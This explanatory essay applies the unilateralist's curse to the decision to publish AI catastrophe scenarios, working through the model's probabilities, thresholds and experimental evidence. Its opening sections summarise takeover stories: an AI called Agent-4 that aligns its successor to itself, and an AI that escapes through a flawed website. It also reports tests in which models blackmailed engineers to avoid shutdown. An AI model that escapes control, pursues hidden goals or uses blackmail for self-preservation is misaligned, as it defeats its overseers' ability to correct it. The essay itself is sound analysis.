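# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Publication of AI Catastrophe Scenarios

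## Why publishing an AI catastrophe scenario is a disputed act

An AI catastrophe scenario is a published narrative or structured account of how advanced AI could cause mass death or take control from humans. Some are short stories, others are forecasts in story form with dates and figures, and a few have little plot and classify the possible disasters. Most authors work on AI or write about its risks, and they publish in the hope of making the disaster less likely. Some people who share that hope don't think publishing helps.

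Many of these texts first appear online. LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has a page called *AI Risk Concrete Stories* that lists nearly fifty posts from 2020 onwards. Its definition is close to the one above: narratives that make abstract risks tangible by describing specific ways AI systems might harm people. Some of the posts are replies to other people's stories, so the number of actual scenarios is smaller.

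### Four examples

Probably the best-known AI catastrophe scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of the near future released in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI policy work, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which speeds up the research that leads to the next. A Chinese rival trails by some months, and Chinese spies plan to steal the American models. *AI 2027* gives figures for almost everything, including China's share of the world's AI computing power (about 12 per cent in mid-2026). Eventually OpenBrain has reason to suspect that one of the agents, Agent-4, is misaligned,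 meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which aligns its successor to itself. In the more hopeful "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

Two months earlier, on 7 February 2025, Joshua Clymer had published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" on X and LessWrong. The piece has a single author and takes about half an hour to read.

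An older story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, published in March 2022 by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is more openly fiction. In it, a researcher starts a routine training run and goes out to the bars. Overnight the program stumbles on an improvement to itself and begins to model itself as an agent in the world. It has read old web pages about an evil AI called Clippy, and it assigns a tiny but growing probability to being Clippy. It escapes through a badly coded website, and within days it is renting computers with money from a flawed cryptocurrency. Gwern wanted to help readers picture a "hard takeoff", a leap from ordinary to overwhelming ability in hours or days, using only the kinds of neural network already known in 2022.

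An essay of July 2026 on a computer scientist's blog, Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, is barely a story at all. The author supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks what could have led there. The answers fall into five families:

- people use AI to commit a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon;
- humans lose control of misaligned systems;
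- a few people use AI to gather power;
- world power shifts towards authoritarian states;
- a "hot mess", in which many lesser failures add up.

If things do go badly, the author's guess is the "hot mess" scenario, described in a short narrative. Job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack carried out with AI's help frightens the US government into restricting new models, development moves into secret, and a race with China ends with one side tempted to strike first. The author doesn't expect this to happen and thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

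### What authors hope for and what critics fear

People who hear that AI might take over the world tend to ask how, and an abstract argument about goals and capabilities rarely satisfies them. A scenario answers the question directly. Writers also use scenarios to test plans. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, argues that trying to write a plausible story in which your policy helps often reveals the step that does not work. While drafting its own scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, noticed that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist yet, and went back to add a crash programme to build it. The team says the exercise changed its policy priorities. Windows on Theory compares scenarios because a measure against one disaster may feed another. For example, restricting the best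 models to a few trusted users makes misuse harder but also concentrates power. Writers also hope to move the public and the government. *AI 2027* was intended to start a broad conversation, and its team planned prizes for the best rival scenarios. Concrete predictions also let readers check years later who was right.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people definite hypotheses to work with. The AI 2027 team therefore aimed for as much plausibility as that level of detail allowed. If a story has ten turns, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. A scenario can therefore be its author's best guess and still probably not happen. AI Futures Project adds that writers and readers may come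 to overestimate the likelihood of a future because they have pictured it in detail.

Critics also worry that a convincing account of how an AI system could seize power, or help someone kill a great many people, may give a malicious reader ideas. It may also affect AI models, since companies train them on text from the internet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests with fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the developer Anthropic attributes its own model's blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". A story about a close contest with China might persuade officials to speed up AI development, and people still dispute whether *AI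 2027* did so. Some critics object that the scenario makes doom look inevitable. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that he had been trying to predict, not to entertain or to prove that everyone will die, though he granted that the text has those effects. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) argues that speculation about catastrophe already shapes policy and draws attention from the harms that AI does now. It bases this on a review of 81 academic papers, which does not cover blog posts or web fiction.

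### Information hazards

Part of this worry is usually called an "information hazard". In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues many types but does not try to work out how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

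Bostrom distinguishes the hazards partly by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public, because pointing out the most potent of the countless ways to do harm shortens an adversary's search. An evocation hazard comes from the way something is presented, because a vivid description can trigger mental processes that dry prose does not.

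Bostrom does not discuss AI catastrophe scenarios there, so what follows is an inference from his categories. Data hazards look like the easiest to avoid, since a story can usually leave out technical instructions. Attention hazards are much harder to avoid, because a good scenario writer rejects the weak routes to disaster and keeps the most convincing one, a selection that a malicious reader would also want. Bostrom makes the general point that the better defence planners concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A more convincing scenario is thus both better for testing plans and riskier to publish. Evocation hazards matter too, given that *AI 2027* used a professional writer to make the text gripping.

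Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A scenario as a whole is a conjecture, though it may contain truths, for instance that a certain kind of system is poorly defended, and those can be information hazards. But if officials start a race because they believed a forecast that was wrong, the harm falls outside the definition, since Bostrom deliberately set aside the damage that false information does. The effect on AI models also fits his categories awkwardly. The closest is the template hazard, where a person picks up bad traits by emulating a bad role model, and he had human beings in mind. A writer who asked only whether a scenario is an information hazard would miss some of what the critics are worried about.

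### Who decides

In most cases, the author decides whether to publish. The *AI 2027* team used its own website, as Gwern had done with the Clippy story. Clymer posted to a social network. The 2026 essay appeared on a blog, with a note that the opinions were personal and did not represent OpenAI or Harvard. No editor could reject these texts, and no law required a licence or a regulator's approval. The *AI 2027* team asked outsiders to comment on drafts but was not obliged to.

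Other routes to publication require someone else's approval. A journal received the critique by Bareis and colleagues on 20 August 2025 and accepted it on 25 November, after peer review. The UK Government published the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* through an official channel in June 2026, to help policymakers test their assumptions. But an author whose manuscript is rejected by a journal or publishing house can still put it online the same evening.

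One willing person is enough to publish a scenario, so keeping it out of circulation takes restraint from everyone who could have written it. That may be a fair number of people, since the long list on LessWrong suggests that the skills are not very rare. A writer who has thought of a plausible route to catastrophe should probably assume that somebody else has too. If nobody has published it, perhaps the others never got round to it. Kokotajlo told Kevin Frazier on the Lawfare podcast that very few people think about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in the form of concrete stories. Or perhaps they feared for their reputations, which Bostrom classes as a signalling hazard, giving the example of a serious academic who avoids a subject because cranks are fond of it. They may also have considered publishing and concluded that it would do harm.

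Different reasons for withholding a scenario look the same to outsiders. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which stopped at 2026. He later said that he had "chickened out" of going further, in the forum post where he, Lifland and colleagues presented *AI 2027*. Readers in 2021 could not tell whether he thought the later years were too dangerous to describe, thought they were too uncertain, or had lost his nerve.

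A writer considering whether to publish an AI catastrophe scenario may notice that others could have published something similar and have not. The right inference depends on why they haven't. If the others were busy or embarrassed, their silence is no evidence about whether the scenario is safe to publish. If they considered publishing and decided against it, the one person who goes ahead may be the one who most underestimated the harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

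## The model and its numbers

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, start with a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them could take an initiative, meaning a step that affects the rest, such as releasing a piece of information. Each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, and the highest estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the resulting excess of initiatives the unilateralist's curse. A unilateralist situation is one in which each member can carry out an initiative, or block it, whatever the others think.

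### The hydrogen bomb article

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of an article about the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a small American monthly. In their account, people believed in the late 1970s that only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. The magazine's staff thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War because it left policy to a security elite whom the public could not properly question. They pieced the mechanism together and decided to print it. They recognised that this could help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb, but judged that undermining the secrecy was worth the risk.

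Howard Morland, who wrote the article, described himself as "a nuclear weapons abolitionist, for practical as well as moral reasons" (Morland, 2005). He was not after money or military advantage. The US government sued in 1979 to stop publication. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government eventually dropped the case because the information had appeared elsewhere, and the article ran that November.

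One group's favourable judgement was enough for publication here, though every government with the secret had decided against it. The case also suggests that it is easy to undercount the people who can act, since the magazine's staff found the secret without being among its official holders. The case fits the model less well on motives. A government might keep a bomb design secret for national advantage, so the four governments' silence is weak evidence that publication would have been bad for the world. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that the magazine was wrong, and say it is perhaps too soon to tell.

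### One favourable estimate is enough

The model has N agents. The initiative's true value, V*, is its net effect on the common good, which is positive if it does good overall and negative if it does harm. No agent knows V*, but each has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, and the errors are independent. An agent acts if their estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing. F(x) is the probability that an agent's error is no greater than x.

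Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent acts by mistake if the error is big enough to push the estimate above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V*. The agent holds back with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. Otherwise at least one of them acts, so:

P(at least one agent acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

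To calculate probabilities, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Value is then measured in units of a typical error, so an initiative with V* = −1 does harm equal in size to a typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent holds back from that initiative 84.1 per cent of the time and wrongly acts 15.9 per cent of the time. The figures for more agents are as follows.

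| Number of agents | Chance that someone acts when V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts when V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | over 99.9% |

According to the paper, the chance of a mistake passes 50 per cent with four agents. The exact figure for four agents is 49.9 per cent, so it takes a fifth to pass 50 per cent, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

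Suppose five people have independently worked out much the same AI catastrophe scenario, and publishing it would do moderate harm. Each judges correctly about five times in six. If each acts on their own judgement, the scenario is still more likely than not to be published.

The chance that someone acts falls sharply as the harm increases. With five agents, someone carries out an initiative with a true value of −0.5 about 84 per cent of the time. At −2 the figure is 11 per cent, and at −3 it is below 1 per cent. So the curse mainly concerns initiatives whose harm is small or moderate compared with the errors people make in judging them. Nobody in a small group is likely to carry out a plainly terrible idea, because that would take a very large error of judgement.

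An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), proves that the chance of a wrongful act approaches certainty as N grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong an agent can be and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit. In that case no agent ever acts, however large the group. The exception doesn't apply to the bell curve, which sets no limit on error.

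Errors affect good initiatives much less, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A harmful initiative goes ahead if just one agent is too optimistic, while a good one fails only if every agent is too pessimistic at once. With four agents and V* = +1, each wrongly holds back 15.9 per cent of the time, and all four do so together about once in 1,600 cases. Once an overly optimistic agent has carried out a harmful initiative, the others cannot make up for the error.

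### The highest estimate and the average estimate

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the "winner's curse". Suppose several firms bid for a plot of land that would be worth the same to any of them, but none knows exactly how much. If each bids its own estimate, the firm with the highest estimate wins. Its estimate is probably too high, so it probably pays too much. The main difference is that the bidder wants a bargain for itself, while the unilateralist wants to benefit everyone. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong draws the same parallel and says the original paper's argument "has the advantage of being true", but he is more interested in where it matters in practice.

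Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate, which economists call bid shading, but they don't always do so. Eyster and Rabin (2005) explain the winner's curse by supposing that people correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A bidder who makes this mistake sees rivals drop out and doesn't think enough about why. Someone deciding whether to publish could make the same mistake about other people's silence.

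In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a more encouraging result about groups. His jury theorem shows that if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 3*, attributes this to the law of large numbers, by which many independent errors tend to cancel out.

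Bostrom and colleagues state the jury theorem in terms of the group's average estimate, which gets closer to the truth as people join. The unilateralist's curse depends on the highest estimate, which gets further away. Under the bell-curve assumption, the highest of four estimates is on average 1.03 above the true value, the highest of ten is 1.54 above it, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. In the earlier example of four agents and an initiative with a true value of −1, the agents would go wrong 2.3 per cent of the time if they acted only when the average of their estimates was positive. If any one of them could act alone, the same agents with the same information would go wrong 49.9 per cent of the time.

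### Good motives and unbiased judgement

All the agents in the model want the same outcome. They disagree only about whether the initiative would bring it about, so better motives would not remove the curse. This distinguishes the curse from an arms race or a scramble for profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence, blurs the distinction by using the curse's name for an effect of rivalry. In its model, a developer who greatly fears catastrophe and distrusts a rival's safety measures has a reason to race faster. That may well happen, but the 2016 model has no rivals, and nobody in it gains by being first.

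No agent in the model is biased. Each is as likely to judge the initiative too low as too high. The bias appears only in the group, because only the high errors lead to action. So a writer who checks their own reasoning for wishful thinking and finds none still faces the problem. Real people also have biases. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone tends towards optimism, even a lone agent may carry out a bad initiative. If everyone tends towards pessimism, the curse can partly offset that error, though a large enough group will again produce someone who goes ahead.

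### Supposing that nobody else will act

So far, each agent has acted on any positive estimate without considering the others. A more reflective agent would notice that their decision matters only if everyone else holds back, since the material comes out anyway if someone else publishes it. The agent should therefore estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has held back. If the others are equally sensible and well meaning, their holding back suggests that their estimates were lower.

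Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed this kind of reasoning for juries that need a unanimous verdict to convict. One juror's vote decides the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who thinks the defendant innocent has to consider what the others must have seen. An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, applies the reasoning to the curse. In its simplest version, publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person gets an impression that is right with a fixed probability. If three people's impressions are each right 75 per cent of the time, one favourable impression on its own makes publication 75 per cent likely to be good. If the other two people have stayed silent because their impressions were unfavourable, the probability falls to 25 per cent. Someone who knew that the others published on every favourable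 impression would therefore do better to stay silent.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to their model by raising the threshold for action, so that an agent acts only if their estimate is above some positive level T. To find the best T, they need an assumption about how good or bad initiatives tend to be in general. They assume that true values also follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1, so initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and true values are spread as widely as errors. They also assume that all the agents know this, know how many of them there are, and use the same threshold.

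If an agent in a group of four has an estimate of exactly +1, the best guess from that estimate alone is +0.5, because true values centre on zero and vary as much as the errors do. The agent then supposes that the other three have all held back, which means their estimates were all below +1. This lowers the expected value almost exactly to zero. An agent with a higher estimate still expects some benefit and should act, and one with a lower estimate should not, so the right threshold for four agents is about 1.

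In general, the best T is the level at which an agent whose estimate is exactly T, supposing that everyone else's is lower, expects the initiative to be worth nothing. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues find it by maximising the group's expected payoff. For each possible true value V, they multiply V by its probability and by the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T, which is 1 − F(T − V)^N, then add up the results. Both methods give a best threshold of zero for one agent, 0.541 for two and 0.999 for four.

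A formula elsewhere in the working paper could mislead a reader who used it. It updates the agent's belief on the fact of having the highest estimate, averaged over every estimate the agent might have had. That fact alone is no evidence, because each of N similar agents has a 1/N chance of having the highest estimate whether the initiative is good or bad. Having the highest estimate is informative when combined with the estimate's value, such as +1. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 don't depend on this error.

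### What the higher threshold costs

A raised threshold stops some good initiatives along with the bad ones. For four agents, these are the chances that at least one acts.

| True value of the initiative | Acting on any positive estimate | Acting only on estimates above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| −0.5 | 77.1% | 24.2% |
| +0.5 | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| +1 | 99.9% | 93.8% |

Wrongful action falls by about 41 percentage points for an initiative worth −1, while rightful action falls by only about 6 for one worth +1. Rightful action falls more for initiatives that are only slightly good, and nearly a quarter of those worth +0.5 no longer happen.

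The average payoff over the range of good and bad initiatives that the paper assumes shows the net effect more clearly. Someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per initiative. One ordinary agent deciding alone, with a threshold of zero, would gain 0.28. Four agents who each act on any positive estimate gain only 0.23, so adding three well-meaning people makes things worse. If the four raise their threshold to 1, they gain 0.33, more than the lone agent, because a good initiative has four chances of an estimate above 1 and a bad one seldom gets any.

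In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers agents who share the same goals, are equally likely to receive any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. He proves that the best rule they can all follow is also a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the expected result by using a different threshold while the others follow the rule.

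The right threshold depends on why the others are silent as well as on how many of them there are. Suppose three members of a group of four ignore the curse and act on any positive estimate. If they have stayed silent, all three must have judged the initiative harmful. Under the paper's other assumptions, the fourth should then act only on an estimate above about 2.5. If the other three would have stayed silent whatever they thought, the fourth can use a threshold of zero.

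The threshold works well partly because estimates in the model are finely graded, and a very high one is strong evidence that the initiative is good. In *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, people have only a favourable or an unfavourable impression, so there is no higher level to wait for. Reasoning about the others then seems to go in circles, because if everyone stays silent regardless of their impression, silence is no longer informative and publishing looks sensible again. People with a favourable impression can solve this by publishing only some of the time, at random. With fifteen people whose impressions are 75 per cent accurate, and mistakes of both kinds equally bad, each person with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. The group then publishes 43 per cent of harmful material, down from 99 per cent when everyone follows their own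 impression, and misses about 18 per cent of good material. The essay calls such rational agents "still rather lousy", and finds that they would do much better by pooling their judgements in a vote.

### Whether people make the adjustment

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, on how people behave in these situations. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges, and AI researchers. In others, members of the public played games for money. In each experiment, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

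Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of one of the games. One of two boxes, A or B, holds a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each player privately receives a hint about where the prize is and the probability that the hint is right, which ranges from just over half to certainty. A lone player should choose B whenever the hint favours it. Under the decisive-agent reasoning, a group member should insist on B only if the hint for it is at least about 67 per cent reliable in a group of two, 74 per cent in a group of three and 89 per cent in a group of ten.

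Lewis and colleagues found that people in the experiments often imposed the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from a step that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they acted too often overall. The fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions could well describe a handful of experts with a dangerous idea, but they are a poorer fit for a large and scattered set of writers.

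Other evidence shows that people can reason as if their vote were decisive, at least in a simple game with explicit rules. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six played a game modelled on a jury. When conviction had to be unanimous, many participants voted to convict although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts for people who reason this way. A writer with a draft has no explicit rules, and may not realise that anyone else is in the same position.

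### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues draw from this a general rule they call the principle of conformity. Under this rule, people acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or block an initiative alone, by as much as it takes to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, were everyone to follow it, people's power to act alone would not be expected beforehand to lead to too many or too few initiatives.

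The principle thus sets an amount of caution, and agents can exceed it. If the four agents in the earlier example raised their threshold from 1 to 3, they would carry out an initiative worth +1 only 8.8 per cent of the time. They would avoid almost all harmful initiatives but give up most of the good ones. People can also become too cautious by accident if they adjust twice. Someone whose estimates already run one unit too low acts exactly like an unbiased person with a threshold of 1, and doesn't need a further unit of caution.

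The paper describes three ways to follow the principle. One is collective deliberation, in which people share their information and reasoning, hoping to agree before anyone acts. This addresses the source of the problem, which is that each person has only some of the relevant information. But people may not know who else is in the group, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. When the initiative is itself the release of information, telling the others also spreads what some of them might want to contain.

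Another way, which the paper calls meta-rationality, is to adjust one's belief to allow for being the most favourable judge. Raising the threshold does this without any communication. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation, since people are far from ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative can seldom be expressed as a single number. The figures of 0.54 and 1 are therefore of little direct use to a writer, but they suggest that even one or two other potential publishers are a reason for noticeably more caution, provided that those others would have published if they had thought it worthwhile.

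Under moral deference, a person may go on thinking that the others are wrong but still leaves the decision to the group, or to someone who decides on its behalf. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Its simplest example is a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to carry out the initiative may decide. If everyone obeyed, the group would be as reliable as a single agent, wrong 15.9 per cent of the time about an initiative worth −1, however many members it had. The rule works because everyone else gives up the power to act alone, so the tallest person needs no special wisdom. People are unlikely to accept such an arbitrary rule, so Bostrom and colleagues turn to more plausible arrangements, such as existing laws and customs or a vote.

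## Does publishing a scenario meet the model's conditions?

These figures and remedies assume that several people can take the same step, that its value doesn't depend on who takes it, and that they all want the common good. They also assume that people's errors are independent and centre on the truth, and that anyone who holds back does so because they think the step harmful. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the model mainly with irreversible steps. Few real cases match in every respect. Even for Galileo, their 2013 working paper mentions the possible objections that few others could have done what he did and that not everyone involved cared only about the common good. They don't discuss AI catastrophe scenarios, so applying their assumptions to scenario writers is an inference.

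### Several people could do the same thing

News organisations often hold the same information, such as the name of a murder suspect who has not been charged. Only one outlet has to publish it for it to become public, so Bostrom and colleagues conclude that publication becomes more likely as more journalists get access. Several researchers can likewise know of the same route to catastrophe. Suppose five of them each notice that a certain kind of AI system controls something vital and is poorly protected. Once one publishes a scenario based on this weakness, the other four can no longer keep it secret.

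A finished story, by contrast, involves only one agent. Nobody else was about to write Gwern's story about Clippy, with the same plot and the same narrator's eye for detail, so if Gwern had not published it, it would have stayed unpublished. The remaining risk is the ordinary one that a single author misjudges their own work.

Suppose five authors each have a separate story whose true value is −1, and each wrongly publishes 15.9 per cent of the time. Together they publish about 0.8 harmful stories on average. If all five instead have the same idea, also worth −1, and repeating it adds nothing, it is published 57.8 per cent of the time, for an average harm of about 0.58. The separate stories do more harm in total, but only the shared idea shows the curse, because it becomes more likely to be published with each additional person who thinks of it. Each separate story keeps its 15.9 per cent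 chance however many other people are writing, because no author decides for the rest. Someone with a separate story therefore has no reason to raise their threshold just because they have many colleagues.

In most scenarios, the plot is the author's own, but some of the ideas have occurred to others, and many of those are already public. The "hard takeoff" in Gwern's story, for instance, had a name before Gwern wrote about it. If an idea is public, someone has already decided to disclose it, though a new story can still draw attention to it. The full curse applies when someone first discloses an idea that several people hold but none has published, so a writer has to check each idea in a scenario separately.

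The people who hold the idea need not hold it at the same time, and their view of it can change. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat. Someone who withholds an idea may reconsider it when circumstances change, so each holder can have more than one chance to misjudge it.

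New people also discover ideas over time. Suppose one new person a year works out a harmful idea worth −1, and each decides once whether to publish it. The idea has a 57.8 per cent chance of being published by the end of the fifth year, the same as if all five people had thought of it at once, and it takes 6.3 years on average to appear. But an early discoverer can't treat the silence of later ones as evidence, since they haven't thought of the idea yet. Early restraint also tends to delay publication, and the delay helps only if people use it, for example to fix the weakness.

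### The value does not depend on who publishes

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value no matter who carries it out. This is roughly true of technical secrets. An attacker who finds a working method on an obscure blog gains as much as one who finds it in a bestseller.

It's much less true of a story that works by persuasion. Officials and journalists had reason to read *AI 2027* because one author had worked at OpenAI and another was a well-known blogger. The same text on a student's personal site would probably have changed fewer minds.

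In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer thread from spring 2021, a reader asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. The explanations he gave as most plausible depend largely on his standing in the field, and an unknown writer who was equally wrong could do far less damage. People might feel obliged to engage with his writing in order to be taken seriously, which could crowd out better work. Or he might argue forcefully for wrong conclusions and leave everyone more mistaken. He pointed out that if he is 80 per cent sure of something and persuades people of it, there is still a 20 per cent chance that he has pushed them in the wrong direction.

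The simplest way to include this in the model is to let the harm grow with the number of readers. A harmful story is then harmful whoever publishes it, but the amount of harm depends on the size of the author's audience. An obscure author who wrongly decides to publish it does a little harm and leaves open the larger decision of whether to bring it to a mass audience. Only people with a mass audience can make that decision, and if any one of them can make the story famous, this smaller group is in a unilateralist situation of its own. A prominent writer who shares an obscure scenario is therefore still taking an initiative in the model's sense.

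Who publishes a scenario can affect whether publication helps or harms, as well as by how much. A security specialist might describe a weakness together with a way to fix it, where a less expert author would describe only the weakness. Someone with a reputation for crying wolf might discredit a warning that officials would have taken seriously from another person. Two people who disagree about publishing can therefore both be right, which the model rules out. A junior researcher may correctly judge that publishing would achieve nothing, while a former laboratory insider correctly judges that it would help. The junior researcher's silence is then poor evidence about what the insider should do.

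So the assumption roughly holds for the danger in a specific idea and fails for the influence of a whole scenario.

### Everyone aims at the common good

Most scenario authors seem to want to prevent the disasters they describe, but they may also gain from publishing. A successful scenario brings readers, invitations and perhaps funding, and raises the profile of the organisation behind it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists now win honours and prizes through claims to originality and precedence, and suspect that little bias against acting alone remains in science. Forecasters have a similar incentive because much of their credit comes from being early.

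In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways in which self-interested people can make the wrong decision for everyone else. What benefits them may harm the common good, or they may overestimate the benefit to themselves. Suppose we add to the 2016 model a private reward for publishing, worth 0.5 in the same units as the common good, and authors give the two equal weight. Each author then publishes whenever their estimate of the story's value to the common good is above −0.5. The chance that a lone author wrongly publishes a story worth −1 rises from 16 to about 31 per cent. If five authors have the same idea for such a story, the chance that at least one publishes it rises from 58 to about 84 per cent.

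Private drawbacks make wrongful publication less likely. Writing a detailed scenario can take months, and the author risks looking foolish. If these drawbacks total 0.5 for each of the five and there is no private reward, the chance that somebody wrongly publishes falls to about 29 per cent. Many authors face both rewards and drawbacks, so it isn't clear whether self-interest makes them more or less likely to publish overall. Kokotajlo's remark that he "chickened out" of continuing his 2021 scenario suggests that the drawbacks can outweigh the rewards.

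Institutions have interests too. An AI company has some reason to prefer stories in which responsible developers prevent disaster over those in which its own product escapes. A group that raises money to study AI risk has some reason to want the risk to look serious. Neither interest shows that a given scenario is wrong or its author insincere, and a disclaimer like the one on the Windows on Theory essay can at least separate a writer's views from an employer's. But these interests make it harder to tell why an institution stays silent. If a company's staff discover a way its models could cause a disaster and tell nobody, they may be protecting the public or the company, much as the four governments with the hydrogen bomb may have been protecting their own advantage.

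Even well-meaning writers may not meet the model's conditions, because they can disagree about what the common good is. One writer may think it vital that the United States develops advanced AI before China does, and another may think any race disastrous. If a scenario persuades officials to speed up, the first will consider it a success and the second a failure, even if they agree on exactly what will happen. Bostrom and colleagues take no position on how people's wellbeing adds up to the common good, but their model requires a single true value that everyone is trying to estimate. Where writers differ in values, averaging their estimates produces a compromise between them rather than a more accurate estimate.

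The assumption is a fair approximation for a few colleagues with similar values and little to gain, but it holds only partly for everyone who might write about AI catastrophe, including companies and governments.

### Errors are independent and centre on the truth

People who write about AI risk tend to read the same forums and comment on one another's drafts. If an influential essay is wrong about how governments respond to warnings, many of these writers may make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are likely to have information that isn't independent, different starting assumptions, and no exact knowledge of how many other agents there are. They say their equations could allow for this, but the model would become far more complex. A commenter on *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes a similar point about that essay's analysis, which also relies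 on independent errors.

A simple version lets half the variance of each agent's error come from a source that affects all agents equally and half from the agent's own judgement, so the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5. For a given shared error c, measured in its own standard deviations, an agent holds back from an initiative worth −1 with probability F(√2 − c), where F is the bell-curve probability used earlier. Raising this to the power of the number of agents gives the probability that they all hold back for that c, and averaging over the possible values of c gives the overall probability.

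| Number of agents | Chance that someone acts when V* = −1, independent errors | Same, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% |

The curse is weaker when people's errors are correlated, but still considerable. Five people with correlated errors behave like a smaller group, and with a correlation of 1 they would behave like one person. Less caution is needed as well. Under the assumptions that gave four agents a best threshold of about 1, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.7, because each person learns less from the others' estimates being lower.

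Correlation also makes the group's pooled judgement less reliable. If four people acted only when the average of their estimates was positive, they would wrongly carry out the initiative 10.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent if their errors were independent. They would still make this mistake less often than a lone judge. When four friends give a writer the same opinion, their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one friend's opinion but weaker than four independent opinions.

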